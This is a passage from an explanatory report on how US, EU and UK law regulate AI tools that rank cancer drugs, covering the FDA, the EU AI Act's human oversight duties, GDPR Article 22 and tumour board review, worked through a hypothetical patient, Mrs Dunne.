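Artera's authorisation created a category for software that estimates cancer prognosis from images. Mrs Dunne's model would not fit that category because it ranks drugs using genetic data. Its developer would probably need a separate De Novo decision or premarket approval, with evidence that the model can predict which drug suits which patient. The developer might prefer to seek authorisation for a prognostic score, which would not require comparing treatments. Doctors could still use that score to choose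 drugs, because US law generally lets them use an authorised device for purposes not listed on its label.

### Changing the model afterwards

A developer normally needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For changes it can specify in advance, the developer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan that describes each change, how the developer will test it and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the developer can then make those changes without another submission.

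Artera's plan covers only one kind of change, adding more FDA-cleared slide scanners. Images from different scanners vary in colour and sharpness, so a model that works on images from one scanner may misread images from another. If Artera departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new 510(k).

Retraining a model is a bigger change because it can alter the scores. After an update, Mrs Dunne's 48% might become 40% although her tumour had not changed, and fruquintinib might no longer rank first. A change control plan can cover some retraining if the FDA accepts the developer's tests and limits. The board would then need to know which version produced the score and whether the published validation applies to that version. The Institute of Medicine's advice to lock a model before validating it is compatible with such a plan only if the developer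 also validates each new version.

The FDA has not promised to accept such plans for every AI product. One commenter asked it to let makers of approved cancer tests add AI slide-reading software through a plan. The agency replied in *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026) that it would decide based on each submission.

### Companion diagnostics

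A companion diagnostic, such as the KRAS G12C test for sotorasib, restricts treatment more than ArteraAI Prostate does, because the drug's label can limit the approved use to patients who test positive. The FDA reviews evidence linking the test to the drug's effects, usually from the trial that supported the drug's approval. The oncologist may receive only a positive or negative result, which is less detailed than a figure such as 48% but is backed by stronger evidence.

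A companion diagnostic's positive and negative results need not be equally conclusive. The 2017 version of the FDA's *List of Cleared or Approved Companion Diagnostic Devices* includes a test for EGFR mutations in lung cancer that can use either tumour tissue or blood. A patient with a positive blood result is eligible for the matching drug, but one with a negative result should go on to a biopsy because the blood sample may have missed the mutation.

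When a test shows that a patient is eligible for a drug, the oncologist still has to decide, among other things, whether the patient is well enough for it, what dose to give and whether another treatment should come first. She can legally prescribe the drug to a patient who tests negative, though an insurer may refuse to pay. Some drug labels mention a test without making it essential. AgencyIQ's *Industry comments on downclassifying cancer tests* notes that people sometimes call these tests complementary diagnostics. Their results inform the choice of treatment but do not determine eligibility.

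In many of these tests, a pathologist judges a stained slide by eye. In June 2026, the FDA approved one that checks for loss of the protein PTEN in prostate cancer, to identify patients who may benefit from a combination that includes the drug Truqap (Roche, 2026). A pathologist who doubts the result can re-examine the slide or ask a colleague to look at it.

In Roche's TROP2 test for lung cancer, a machine stains the tissue, a scanner photographs it, and an algorithm measures the protein TROP2 in hundreds of thousands of cells. The algorithm's score reflects how much of the protein sits on the cells' outer membranes. Roche says in *How AI-powered computational pathology is revolutionizing precision medicine* (2026) that nobody could arrive at this result just by looking through a microscope, yet it gives pathologists the job of validating the algorithm's work. They can check that the stain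 worked and that the algorithm analysed the right tissue, but by Roche's account they cannot check the score by eye.

Roche reports 94% agreement among 12 laboratories and 100% agreement among 36 pathologists who reviewed the same samples, which suggests that the test is reproducible. High agreement doesn't show that the test selects the right patients, because pathologists who rely on the same algorithm will share its mistakes.

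The test is not yet a companion diagnostic. The FDA gave it breakthrough designation in 2025 (Roche, 2025), which offers developers closer contact with the agency and priority review but is not approval. In May 2026 the test was available only for research, and Roche planned a clinical launch for 2027.

Evidence that would support a launch is still being gathered. TROPION-Lung17, announced in January 2026 on Business Wire, is the first phase III trial to select patients by a positive TROP2 score. It compares datopotamab deruxtecan with chemotherapy, and Oncology Pipeline's *Astra’s Datroway biomarker gives and it takes away* lists its results as due after 2027. Because everyone in the trial has a positive score, it can show whether the drug helps such patients but not whether patients with negative scores would benefit as much. TROPION-Lung07, with results due in 2027, may be more informative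 about that difference because it will report outcomes for all its patients as well as for those with positive scores.

### A lower risk class for cancer companion diagnostics

The FDA has been moving these tests from class III to class II, one technology at a time.

| Technology | What it detects | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In situ hybridisation | Particular genes or stretches of DNA, in tissue on a slide | Class II under a final order of August 2026 |
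| Nucleic acid tests, including sequencing | Mutations and other genetic markers | Proposed in November 2025, not yet final |
| Immunohistochemistry | Proteins, by staining tissue on a slide | Proposed in November 2026, with comments due by January 11, 2027 |

A new test in class II needs a 510(k) and has to meet special controls, but it no longer needs premarket approval. Gayed (2026) supports the FDA's latest proposal in the investment newsletter article *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests*. The proposal would cut the filing fee from $636,732 to $28,653 and the FDA's target for a decision from 180 days of review to 90.

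Gayed argues mainly from the safety record of these protein tests. Since 1998 the FDA has approved 22 original applications for them, and its database holds 48 reports of adverse events, more than 70% of which mention no known harm to a patient. There have been 11 recalls, none in the most serious category.

That record is reassuring about faults that people notice, but it is weaker evidence about wrong results. A patient with a false negative never gets the drug, and her doctor has no reason to suspect the test. After a false positive, the drug fails, but cancer drugs often fail anyway, so the doctor may not suspect the test. The FDA lists false results as a risk of the hybridisation tests because they can delay a more suitable treatment.

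None of this makes authorisation easy for AI tests. When the FDA issued the August order, it had not authorised any hybridisation test of this kind that used digital pathology, with or without AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Rule to Reclassify Oncology Therapeutic Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems*, the proposed class covers tests for use with a corresponding approved cancer drug. Mrs Dunne's model faces a more basic obstacle because it chooses among three treatments and no drug's label refers to it.

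### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single clinical laboratory designs and runs. For decades the FDA said it had the power to regulate these tests as devices but mostly chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have ended this policy in stages over four years. The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued.

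On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the rule. He held that the legal definition of a device covers physical products, such as machines and reagents, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. Congress had also passed a separate law for laboratories. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

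Laboratories are regulated under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services administers. Inspectors visit laboratories about every two years. Before a laboratory reports results from a test it has developed, it must establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and the range of values it can report.

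These requirements concern analytical validity, or how well the test measures something. CLIA does not require evidence of clinical validity, or whether the result accurately reflects the patient's disease or response to treatment. A laboratory could show that Mrs Dunne's sample gives 48% every time without showing that the cancer stays under control in 48% of such patients. Duke's pemetrexed signature had its sensitive and resistant labels reversed, but it could have passed a check of repeatability because it would have given the same wrong answer each time. Some outside checks do cover clinical validity. New York State, for example, reviews evidence of it before a laboratory can offer many such tests to patients there.

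Under CLIA, the laboratory director must ensure that the laboratory's methods can give results good enough for patient care, that reports include the information needed to interpret them, and that someone is available to discuss a result with the doctor who ordered it. The laboratory must also give doctors its performance figures if they ask. Mrs Dunne's oncologist could ask how many patients like Mrs Dunne were in the validation study. But CLIA has no list of facts about a model's training that every report must contain, so the oncologist would have to know what to ask.

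Which rules apply can depend on where the software runs. A company that receives tissue at its own laboratory, runs the model there and returns a report can offer the result as a laboratory-developed test, as Artera does with its hormone-therapy prediction. If the company sells the same model to hospitals as software, it is selling a device. The FDA can still regulate some software despite Jordan's emphasis on physical products, because Congress's 2016 exemption for some decision support only makes sense if other software can be a device. The ruling is less clear about a laboratory that buys a model from one company and applies it to sequencing data from another.

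Federal review is not always stricter for predictions that have more influence on treatment. Federal law would have let a laboratory offer Artera's hormone-therapy prediction with much weaker evidence, even though that prediction bears more directly on whether a man takes a drug than the prognosis that the FDA reviewed.

### What record vendors have to disclose

Doctors often see predictions in the electronic health record. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for record software, and most US hospitals use certified software. A final rule from ONC (2024) added requirements for decision support to the programme. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified product has had to give users access to 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include its purpose, uses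 to avoid, training data, external validation, performance and update schedule.

This list, often called an AI model card, would have helped Mrs Dunne's board with two of its questions: how the developer had tested the model and which inputs it used. It would not have explained why the model ranked fruquintinib first for her. The vendor also doesn't have to write one for a tool it doesn't supply, such as a model the hospital built itself or a score in a laboratory's report.

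ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card requirements entirely. ONC still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2026, so the 2024 requirements had not been repealed. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as reasons for the change.

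A doctor with four minutes per patient is unlikely to open a document with 31 entries, so the point about utility has some merit. But the hospital committee that decides whether to switch on a tool has more time and needs the same facts. Without the rule, the committee would have to obtain them by contract.

### What hospitals and clinicians have to do

Hospitals and doctors who receive federal health funding also have duties under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as neural networks. Since May 2025, they have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In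 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the rule that concerned gender identity but left the duty on decision tools in place.

A hospital that used ArteraAI Breast would have to consider the tool's use of age. Using age does not make the tool unlawful, because age can be medically relevant. Mrs Dunne's model uses only mutations and gene activity, so the hospital might not identify it in the required search for listed inputs. The model could still work less well for some groups, for instance if nearly all the patients in its training data had European ancestry. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have to look at results by group to discover the problem.

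Few state laws specifically require a clinician to review an AI treatment recommendation. Texas has come closest with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. It lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell the patient that they are using AI. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers. If an insurer's software classed fruquintinib as not medically necessary for Mrs Dunne, a licensed clinician would have to decide whether to refuse it.

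In Texas, Mrs Dunne would at least learn that a model had helped to choose her treatment, and she could ask what it had left out. Her oncologist would have to review the AI's record, but the statute sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the oncologist to be able to tell whether the ranking is wrong.

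## What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the Texas statute. For high-risk systems, the developer has to design the product so that people can oversee it effectively, and the hospital has to assign that oversight to someone competent. If Mrs Dunne's hospital were in the EU, whether these duties applied would depend first on how device law classified the model.

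### Which device regulation applies

The EU has two regulations for medical devices. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers products that examine samples from the body, such as blood or tissue, and the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers most others. Software can fall under either. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the IVDR applies to software that analyses data from such samples. Mrs Dunne's sequencing data came from a biopsy, so her model falls under the IVDR even though the software never touches the tissue.

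The IVDR's definition of an in vitro diagnostic device also includes a purpose that almost exactly matches the model's. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised 2025) quotes the definition, which lists "to predict treatment response or reactions" as one of the purposes.

Some software uses both kinds of data, and which regulation applies then depends on which data mainly determine the result. One of MDCG's examples is software that calculates the risk of prostate cancer from ultrasound findings, age and laboratory measurements. The lung cancer models that Prelaj and colleagues built from scans, slides and blood tests would be harder to classify than Mrs Dunne's.

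Each regulation has its own risk classes. The IVDR's classes run from A, the lowest, to D. Its Rule 3 puts companion diagnostics in class C, along with devices for managing patients who have a life-threatening disease. Mrs Dunne's model is not tied to a particular drug, so it is probably not a companion diagnostic, but it still fits class C because it helps manage patients with a life-threatening disease.

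Rule 11 of the MDR covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

| What the model mainly uses | Regulation | Likely class |
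|---|---|---|
| Mutations and gene activity from a sequenced tumour, as in Mrs Dunne's case | IVDR | C |
| Scanned pathology slides | IVDR | C |
| CT scans | MDR | IIb or III for incurable cancer |
| Diagnosis, age and published trial results | MDR | IIa or higher |

A developer can't put a class C product on the market until a notified body has assessed it. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that national authorities designate to check products. BSI, which operates one, warns that clinical evidence for sequencing tests can be hard to assemble because few patients have any given rare variant. It is harder still when a test covers several tumour types.

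### Software that helps a doctor prescribe

EU medical device law can cover software even when a doctor makes the final decision. The Court of Justice settled this in the Snitem case, which Minssen and colleagues describe as its first ruling on when stand-alone software is a medical device. The trade association Snitem and Philips France had challenged a French rule that required makers of prescription software to obtain a national certificate. Philips sold a hospital program that checked prescriptions for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

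The Court of Justice ruled in their favour in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017). According to Mondaq's *Classification Of Software As A Medical Device*, the court held that software can be a device if at least one function uses a patient's own data to help the physician prescribe or calculate a dose, even if the software does not act on the patient's body. Since a device with the EU's CE mark can be sold in every member state, France could not demand a second certificate for the same function.

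The Court was interpreting a 1993 directive that the MDR has since replaced. The case for treating Mrs Dunne's model as a device is stronger now, because the MDR's definition of a medical device expressly includes prediction and prognosis.

Snitem also shows how far EU law differs from the US exemption for decision support, since the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's fourth criterion. The simple program that ranks Mrs Dunne's three options by published survival would probably be exempt in the United States. But it would probably be a device in the EU, because it uses her diagnosis to help her oncologist prescribe. A simple search of a library of trials would not be a device under EU law.

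### Why most of this software is high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs third-party assessment. Under MDCG (2025), guidance that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, AI software is high-risk if it falls in class IIa or higher under the MDR, or class B or higher under the IVDR. Since the MDR's Rule 11 starts at class IIa and the IVDR's Rule 3 at class C, nearly all commercial software that predicts drug response by machine learning is high-risk.

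The AI Act might not cover a fixed table that matches mutations to drugs, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce an output. A program that only follows rules written by people can be a medical device without being an AI system.

Describing a ranking as "user assistance" would not exempt its developer from the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes software from the definition of a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that a company sells separately, for its own regulated purpose, as a product in itself, so the exclusion does not apply to it. A ranking built into a larger device would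 still count as a safety component if its failure endangered health, and the draft lists false positives and false negatives among the possible failures.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems have no worked example for a tumour test. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that the draft does not specify device types.

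The duties depend partly on who makes the tool, as with laboratory-developed tests in the United States. The IVDR lets a health institution make and use a device in-house without a notified body if it meets conditions such as not supplying the device to another organisation. MDCG therefore lists in-house devices as not high-risk. If Mrs Dunne's hospital had built the model itself, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply, although the ranking and its possible errors would be the same.

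### Article 14 at a tumour board

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, here the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. It must supply the software so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is about understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for unexpected behaviour. Mrs Dunne's board would need to know how accurate the model was for patients who had already had two treatments. Monitoring requires someone to collect outcomes across patients. If the model gave 50 patients a 48% chance of their cancer staying under control for four months, about 24 should have that outcome. If only 12 did, something would be wrong, but the board could not see this from Mrs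 Dunne's case alone.

Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. A board that has accepted the top-ranked drug for thirty patients in a row is a clear case for a reminder of this risk, though awareness may not reduce the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the AI Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. For example, a developer can print a warning under the ranking but can't give a board more than four minutes to discuss a patient.

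MDCG's account of risk management gives another reason to doubt the value of a warning. It treats human oversight as a way to reduce risk and ranks the available measures: safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and last, information for the user. A developer who relied on a warning alone would be using the weakest type of measure.

Under point (c), the overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. Mrs Dunne's board should not mistake the 48% for her chance of survival. It would also need to know whether the gap between the top two treatments, 48% and 41%, is larger than the model's usual error. Otherwise, it could choose a drug based on a meaningless difference.

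Point (d) protects the freedom to disregard or override the output in any particular case. Mrs Dunne's oncologist might do so because of her blood pressure, which the model does not use. The software must not prevent the oncologist from ordering another drug. But a hospital could still discourage this, for example by asking for a written justification only when a doctor rejects the top choice.

Finally, point (e) requires a way to interrupt the system safely, through a "stop" button or something similar. This makes most sense for machines that act on their own. MDCG discusses surgical robots, which could endanger the patient if they stopped at the wrong moment. Software that only gives advice can stop at any time without physical danger. At a tumour board, the useful equivalent is the power to withdraw the ranking for all patients after a suspected fault, and a plan for running the meeting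 without it.

All five points concern what the overseers are able to do. Article 14 does not require the board to show that it examined a particular ranking. EU lawmakers imposed a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for cancer treatment. A tumour board has more than two members, but they usually discuss the same ranking together rather than checking it separately.

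Regulators will also have trouble testing whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standard exists for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector can more easily check whether a manual describes the training data than whether a tired oncologist would notice a wrong ranking.

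### What the hospital has to do

The hospital is the "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system under its authority. Its main duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

For Mrs Dunne's board, competence would mean that at least one member understood both the sequencing data and the model's validation. A molecular pathologist might qualify, perhaps with a statistician's help. Authority would mean that this person could tell a senior oncologist to set the ranking aside. Support should include time, although Article 26 sets no minimum. A hospital that gave the board four minutes per patient would have trouble arguing that it had given its overseer the necessary support.

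The hospital has several other duties under Article 26:

- It must follow the instructions for use. If these limit the model to patients who have had no more than one previous treatment, it should not be used for Mrs Dunne.
- It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A switch to a sequencing panel that covers fewer genes could therefore be a problem.
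- It must monitor the system and suspend it, and inform the developer and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Six months of logs is just long enough to find out whether Mrs Dunne's cancer stayed under control for four months. It may be too short for studying survival, since more than half the patients on fruquintinib in FRESCO-2 lived longer than that. A hospital that wanted to audit the model properly would keep the logs longer.

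Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Software that is high-risk because it is a medical device is not on that list, so this provision would not entitle Mrs Dunne to know that a model had ranked her treatments, though national law on informed consent might.

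Article 4 already imposes a weaker duty on training, requiring hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems. The July amendment removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and added that a hospital need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the amendment postponed them by a year. *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the dates when the amendment was adopted, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (COBALT) gives the date it took effect.

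| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16, 2026 | The European Parliament adopts its position |
| June 29, 2026 | The Council, which represents national governments, approves the text |
| July 24, 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that may limit overlapping duties |
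| August 2, 2028 | The high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices |

The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards matter because developers want to know in advance what evidence will satisfy an assessor.

If a developer lawfully sells even one copy of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers operators, which include hospitals, so Article 26 would not apply to them either. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, and this deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

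This gives developers a reason to release a product early and then avoid changing it. Keeping a validated model fixed has advantages, as the Duke case showed. But a developer might put off a major redesign that would correct a known weakness, because the redesign would make the product subject to the full requirements.

### The dispute over Annex I

The AI Act might never apply directly to most medical devices. Annex I lists the product laws that work alongside the Act in two sections. AI in Section A products must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. For Section B products, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product law instead. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, but device makers and the trade association MedTech Europe want them moved to Section B.

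They argue mainly that the same product faces two sets of rules. A company selling a class C test must already manage risks, run a quality system, produce clinical evidence and satisfy a notified body. The AI Act adds its own requirements on most of these subjects, and the notified body needs a further designation to assess them. If few bodies have it, there is a real risk of delays. To reduce this risk, the amendment allows a single application for both designations and lets existing device bodies assess AI systems for 18 months under certain conditions.

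Supporters of direct duties can point out that the two sets of rules do not fully overlap. MDCG states that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. Both regulations require manufacturers to reduce errors in use, which could include over-reliance, but Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias and the freedom to override by name. The duplication is also smaller than "double regulation" suggests, because the AI Act lets developers prepare one set of technical documents, extend their existing quality system and use the device law's assessment procedure.

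A stronger reason for keeping medical devices in Section A is that Article 26 puts duties on hospitals, while device law mainly regulates manufacturers. When the amendment moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to carry the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, into machinery law. It also listed several other articles to carry over, but not Article 26. If medical devices were moved to Section B on the same terms, developers would still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals could lose the explicit duty to assign someone competent to do it.

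Negotiators had expected to agree on the 2026 amendment in late April, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Only machinery was moved out of Section A. For the products that remain there, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit overlapping duties, and it can limit them only if product law gives equal or better protection. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26.

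The Commission proposed reforming the MDR and IVDR in December 2025. The proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, would move both regulations to Section B and put some software in lower risk classes. Parliament and the Council must agree on it before it becomes law. If they accept the move before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to a model like Mrs Dunne's.

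### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law already applies to the hospital, whatever happens to the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For decisions based on health or genetic data, the exceptions to this right require either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who has consented can still contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

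A tumour board seems to be outside Article 22 because a doctor decides, but the SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21) makes this less certain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA withheld some details as trade secrets and argued that its customers, not the agency, made the decisions.

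The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court read "decision" broadly, partly to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it had not seen the calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

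Mrs Dunne's board resembles those banks in some ways. It has followed the ranking thirty times in a row without being able to explain it. The developer can explain the ranking but does not choose her treatment. The choice of a cancer drug also affects her at least as seriously as a refused loan would.

There are good arguments against applying the ruling to drug-response scores. The ruling is about contracts, and an oncologist has a professional duty to examine the patient and consider other information. Mrs Dunne can also refuse fruquintinib and ask for another drug, whereas a loan applicant can't override the lender's refusal. The gap in protection may also be smaller if the hospital runs the software on its own patients' data, because it is then responsible under the GDPR for both the score and the treatment decision, and it can demand an explanation from the developer by contract. An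 outside laboratory that calculates the score and sends back a report is in a position closer to SCHUFA's.

Thirty acceptances do not prove that the board drew strongly on the score, so a court would need evidence of how the board reached its decisions. If the members had written down their own choice before seeing each ranking, and it matched the top-ranked drug in 28 of the 30 cases, the ranking would have changed at most two treatments. If they had no view of their own in any of the cases, the ranking might have determined all thirty treatments. The record would show thirty acceptances in both situations.

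SCHUFA's reasoning is therefore most likely to apply to a doctor who routinely prescribes whatever an outside score ranks first, and probably doesn't apply to one who weighs the score against blood counts, earlier side effects and the patient's wishes. If Article 22 did apply, Mrs Dunne could ask for meaningful information about how the model had produced its result. The Court held in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that such information must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

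### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU's older directives, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR and IVDR. Under the British rules, manufacturers can themselves declare that most in vitro tests comply, so a model like Mrs Dunne's could probably reach a hospital in Great Britain without assessment by an outside body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which enforces the rules, plans to replace them with stricter risk classes. UK data protection law has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts,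 though they may take it into account. If an oncologist signed whatever the software ranked first, the decision might count as solely automated under UK law as well.

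## How tumour boards review a prediction and who is responsible

Whether doctors are meaningfully involved in a decision depends mostly on what happens when they meet to discuss it. If the hospital gives Mrs Dunne's board twenty minutes for her case instead of four, the members can check the ranking against her sample, the published evidence, her medical history and her wishes. Each check adds facts the model does not have.

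### Twenty minutes on Mrs Dunne's case

The board starts with the sample, because a mistake there affects everything that follows. *Pan-cancer molecular tumor board experience with biomarker-driven precision immunotherapy* describes how a project manager at the University of California San Diego prepares an agenda listing each patient's treatment history, the molecular test used and the date of the specimen. Cobran (2026) warns in *When actionable genomic findings do not translate into treatment in precision oncology* that an early profile may not represent a cancer that has since progressed. If Mrs Dunne's biopsy was taken before the second round of chemotherapy, resistant cells may since have taken over the tumour, but the model would still give 48%.

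Problems with samples are common. *A nationwide comprehensive genomic profiling and molecular tumor board platform* (Volders, Aftimos and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian study of 872 patients with advanced cancer. The laboratories had too little tissue, DNA or RNA to test 58 of them. They got interpretable results for 93% of the rest, but one of the nine laboratories managed only 76%. The median wait from consent to the board's report was 29 days.

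The board then grades the evidence. Besides ESCAT, boards use OncoKB, a database run by Memorial Sloan Kettering, and a scale from three US professional bodies (AMP, ASCO and CAP). The scales correspond only roughly.

| Evidence linking a tumour feature to a drug | ESCAT | OncoKB | AMP/ASCO/CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established benefit in this cancer | I | 1 or 2 | I |
| Promising clinical results in this cancer | II | 3A | II |
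| Benefit in another cancer | III | 3B | II |
| Laboratory evidence only | IV | 4 | II |

The grades are worth taking seriously. Cobran cites an Australian programme in which matched treatment was linked to longer survival when prospective trials supported the match, but the link was less consistent when the evidence was weaker.

The scales help with drug resistance in Mrs Dunne's case, because OncoKB has separate levels for it and her KRAS mutation is strong evidence against cetuximab and panitumumab, two other colorectal cancer drugs. They don't help with the ranking, which no study has tested. The board should record its judgement of the drugs separately from its judgement of the score, or the good evidence for fruquintinib will seem to support the 48%.

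The board next considers her history of white-cell and blood-pressure problems, which the model does not use. These problems count against the model's second choice, trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab. Her blood pressure is also a concern with regorafenib, though less so than with fruquintinib.

The model can also rank only the options its developer gave it. A clinical trial of a drug aimed at her KRAS mutation might suit her better than any of the three, if she could get to it. Cobran describes a programme in the rural south-eastern United States that matched 27 patients to trials, but only one enrolled. Community oncologists blamed distance, transport and a lack of local trials. Insurance can be another obstacle, even for an approved drug.

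Finally, Mrs Dunne's wishes matter. She wants to avoid infusions, which is another reason against bevacizumab. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports a conference discussion of a 34-year-old Vietnamese woman with rectal cancer whose doctors advised her to transfer to a cancer centre in Hanoi. She insisted on local care so that she could stay near her two young children, a preference that no tumour measurement could have predicted.

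The board recommends fruquintinib, provided that her oncologist first controls her blood pressure and then checks it often. Regorafenib is the alternative. The recommendation matches the model's top choice, but the board ruled out the model's second choice without using the model. The ranking could have affected only the choice between fruquintinib and regorafenib, for which the members also considered side effects. A useful record would include these reasons, the model version, and how much weight the board gave the score. If it contained only "fruquintinib, in line with the model", a later reader could not tell this meeting from the four-minute one.

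### How often boards disagree

Tumour boards can recommend different treatments based on the same data. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* compares two German boards that interpreted the same molecular data from 40 patients in the MASTER programme. Their recommendations overlapped by 66% on average. Earlier studies found agreement between 40% and 86%, but the boards in those studies had far fewer alterations to interpret, with an average of 8 per patient in one study and 2.6 in another, compared with more than 300 in MASTER.

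The overlap coefficient used in the MASTER comparison is also fairly lenient. It is normally the share of the shorter list that appears on the longer one. If one board recommended a single drug and the other recommended five including that one, the overlap would be 100%, although the treatments given might differ.

Tumour boards also disagree about matters other than molecular data. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, 21 German-speaking specialist centres considered the same five common cases of soft-tissue sarcoma. The centres seldom agreed with each other, although consensus within each centre was very high. The paper also describes a British study in which 12 centres considered 21 cases of sarcoma at the back of the abdomen. In 11 of those cases, some centres recommended surgery aimed at a cure and others palliative treatment.

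Consensus within centres is high, but a board's unanimity is weak evidence that it is right, because colleagues share training, habits and often a senior member whose opinion carries the most weight.

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to judge proposed treatments in 50 invented lung cancer cases, chosen to include many difficult ones. The oncologists agreed on 34. Of the 20 treatments the first oncologist judged unsupported, the second agreed on 19. Most of their disagreements were about whether the case contained enough information, or whether an acceptable drug was also the best one. For example, they differed in three cases over crizotinib, an approved drug for tumours with a ROS1 fusion, because one gave more weight to its approval and the other to whether a better drug existed.

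Mrs Dunne's case is of this second sort, because all three drugs are acceptable and the board has to decide which is best for her. If it overrides the model, that doesn't show the model was wrong, because another competent board might have agreed with the model. Finding out whether boards or the model are right more often requires following the outcomes of many patients.

### How often doctors follow a board's advice

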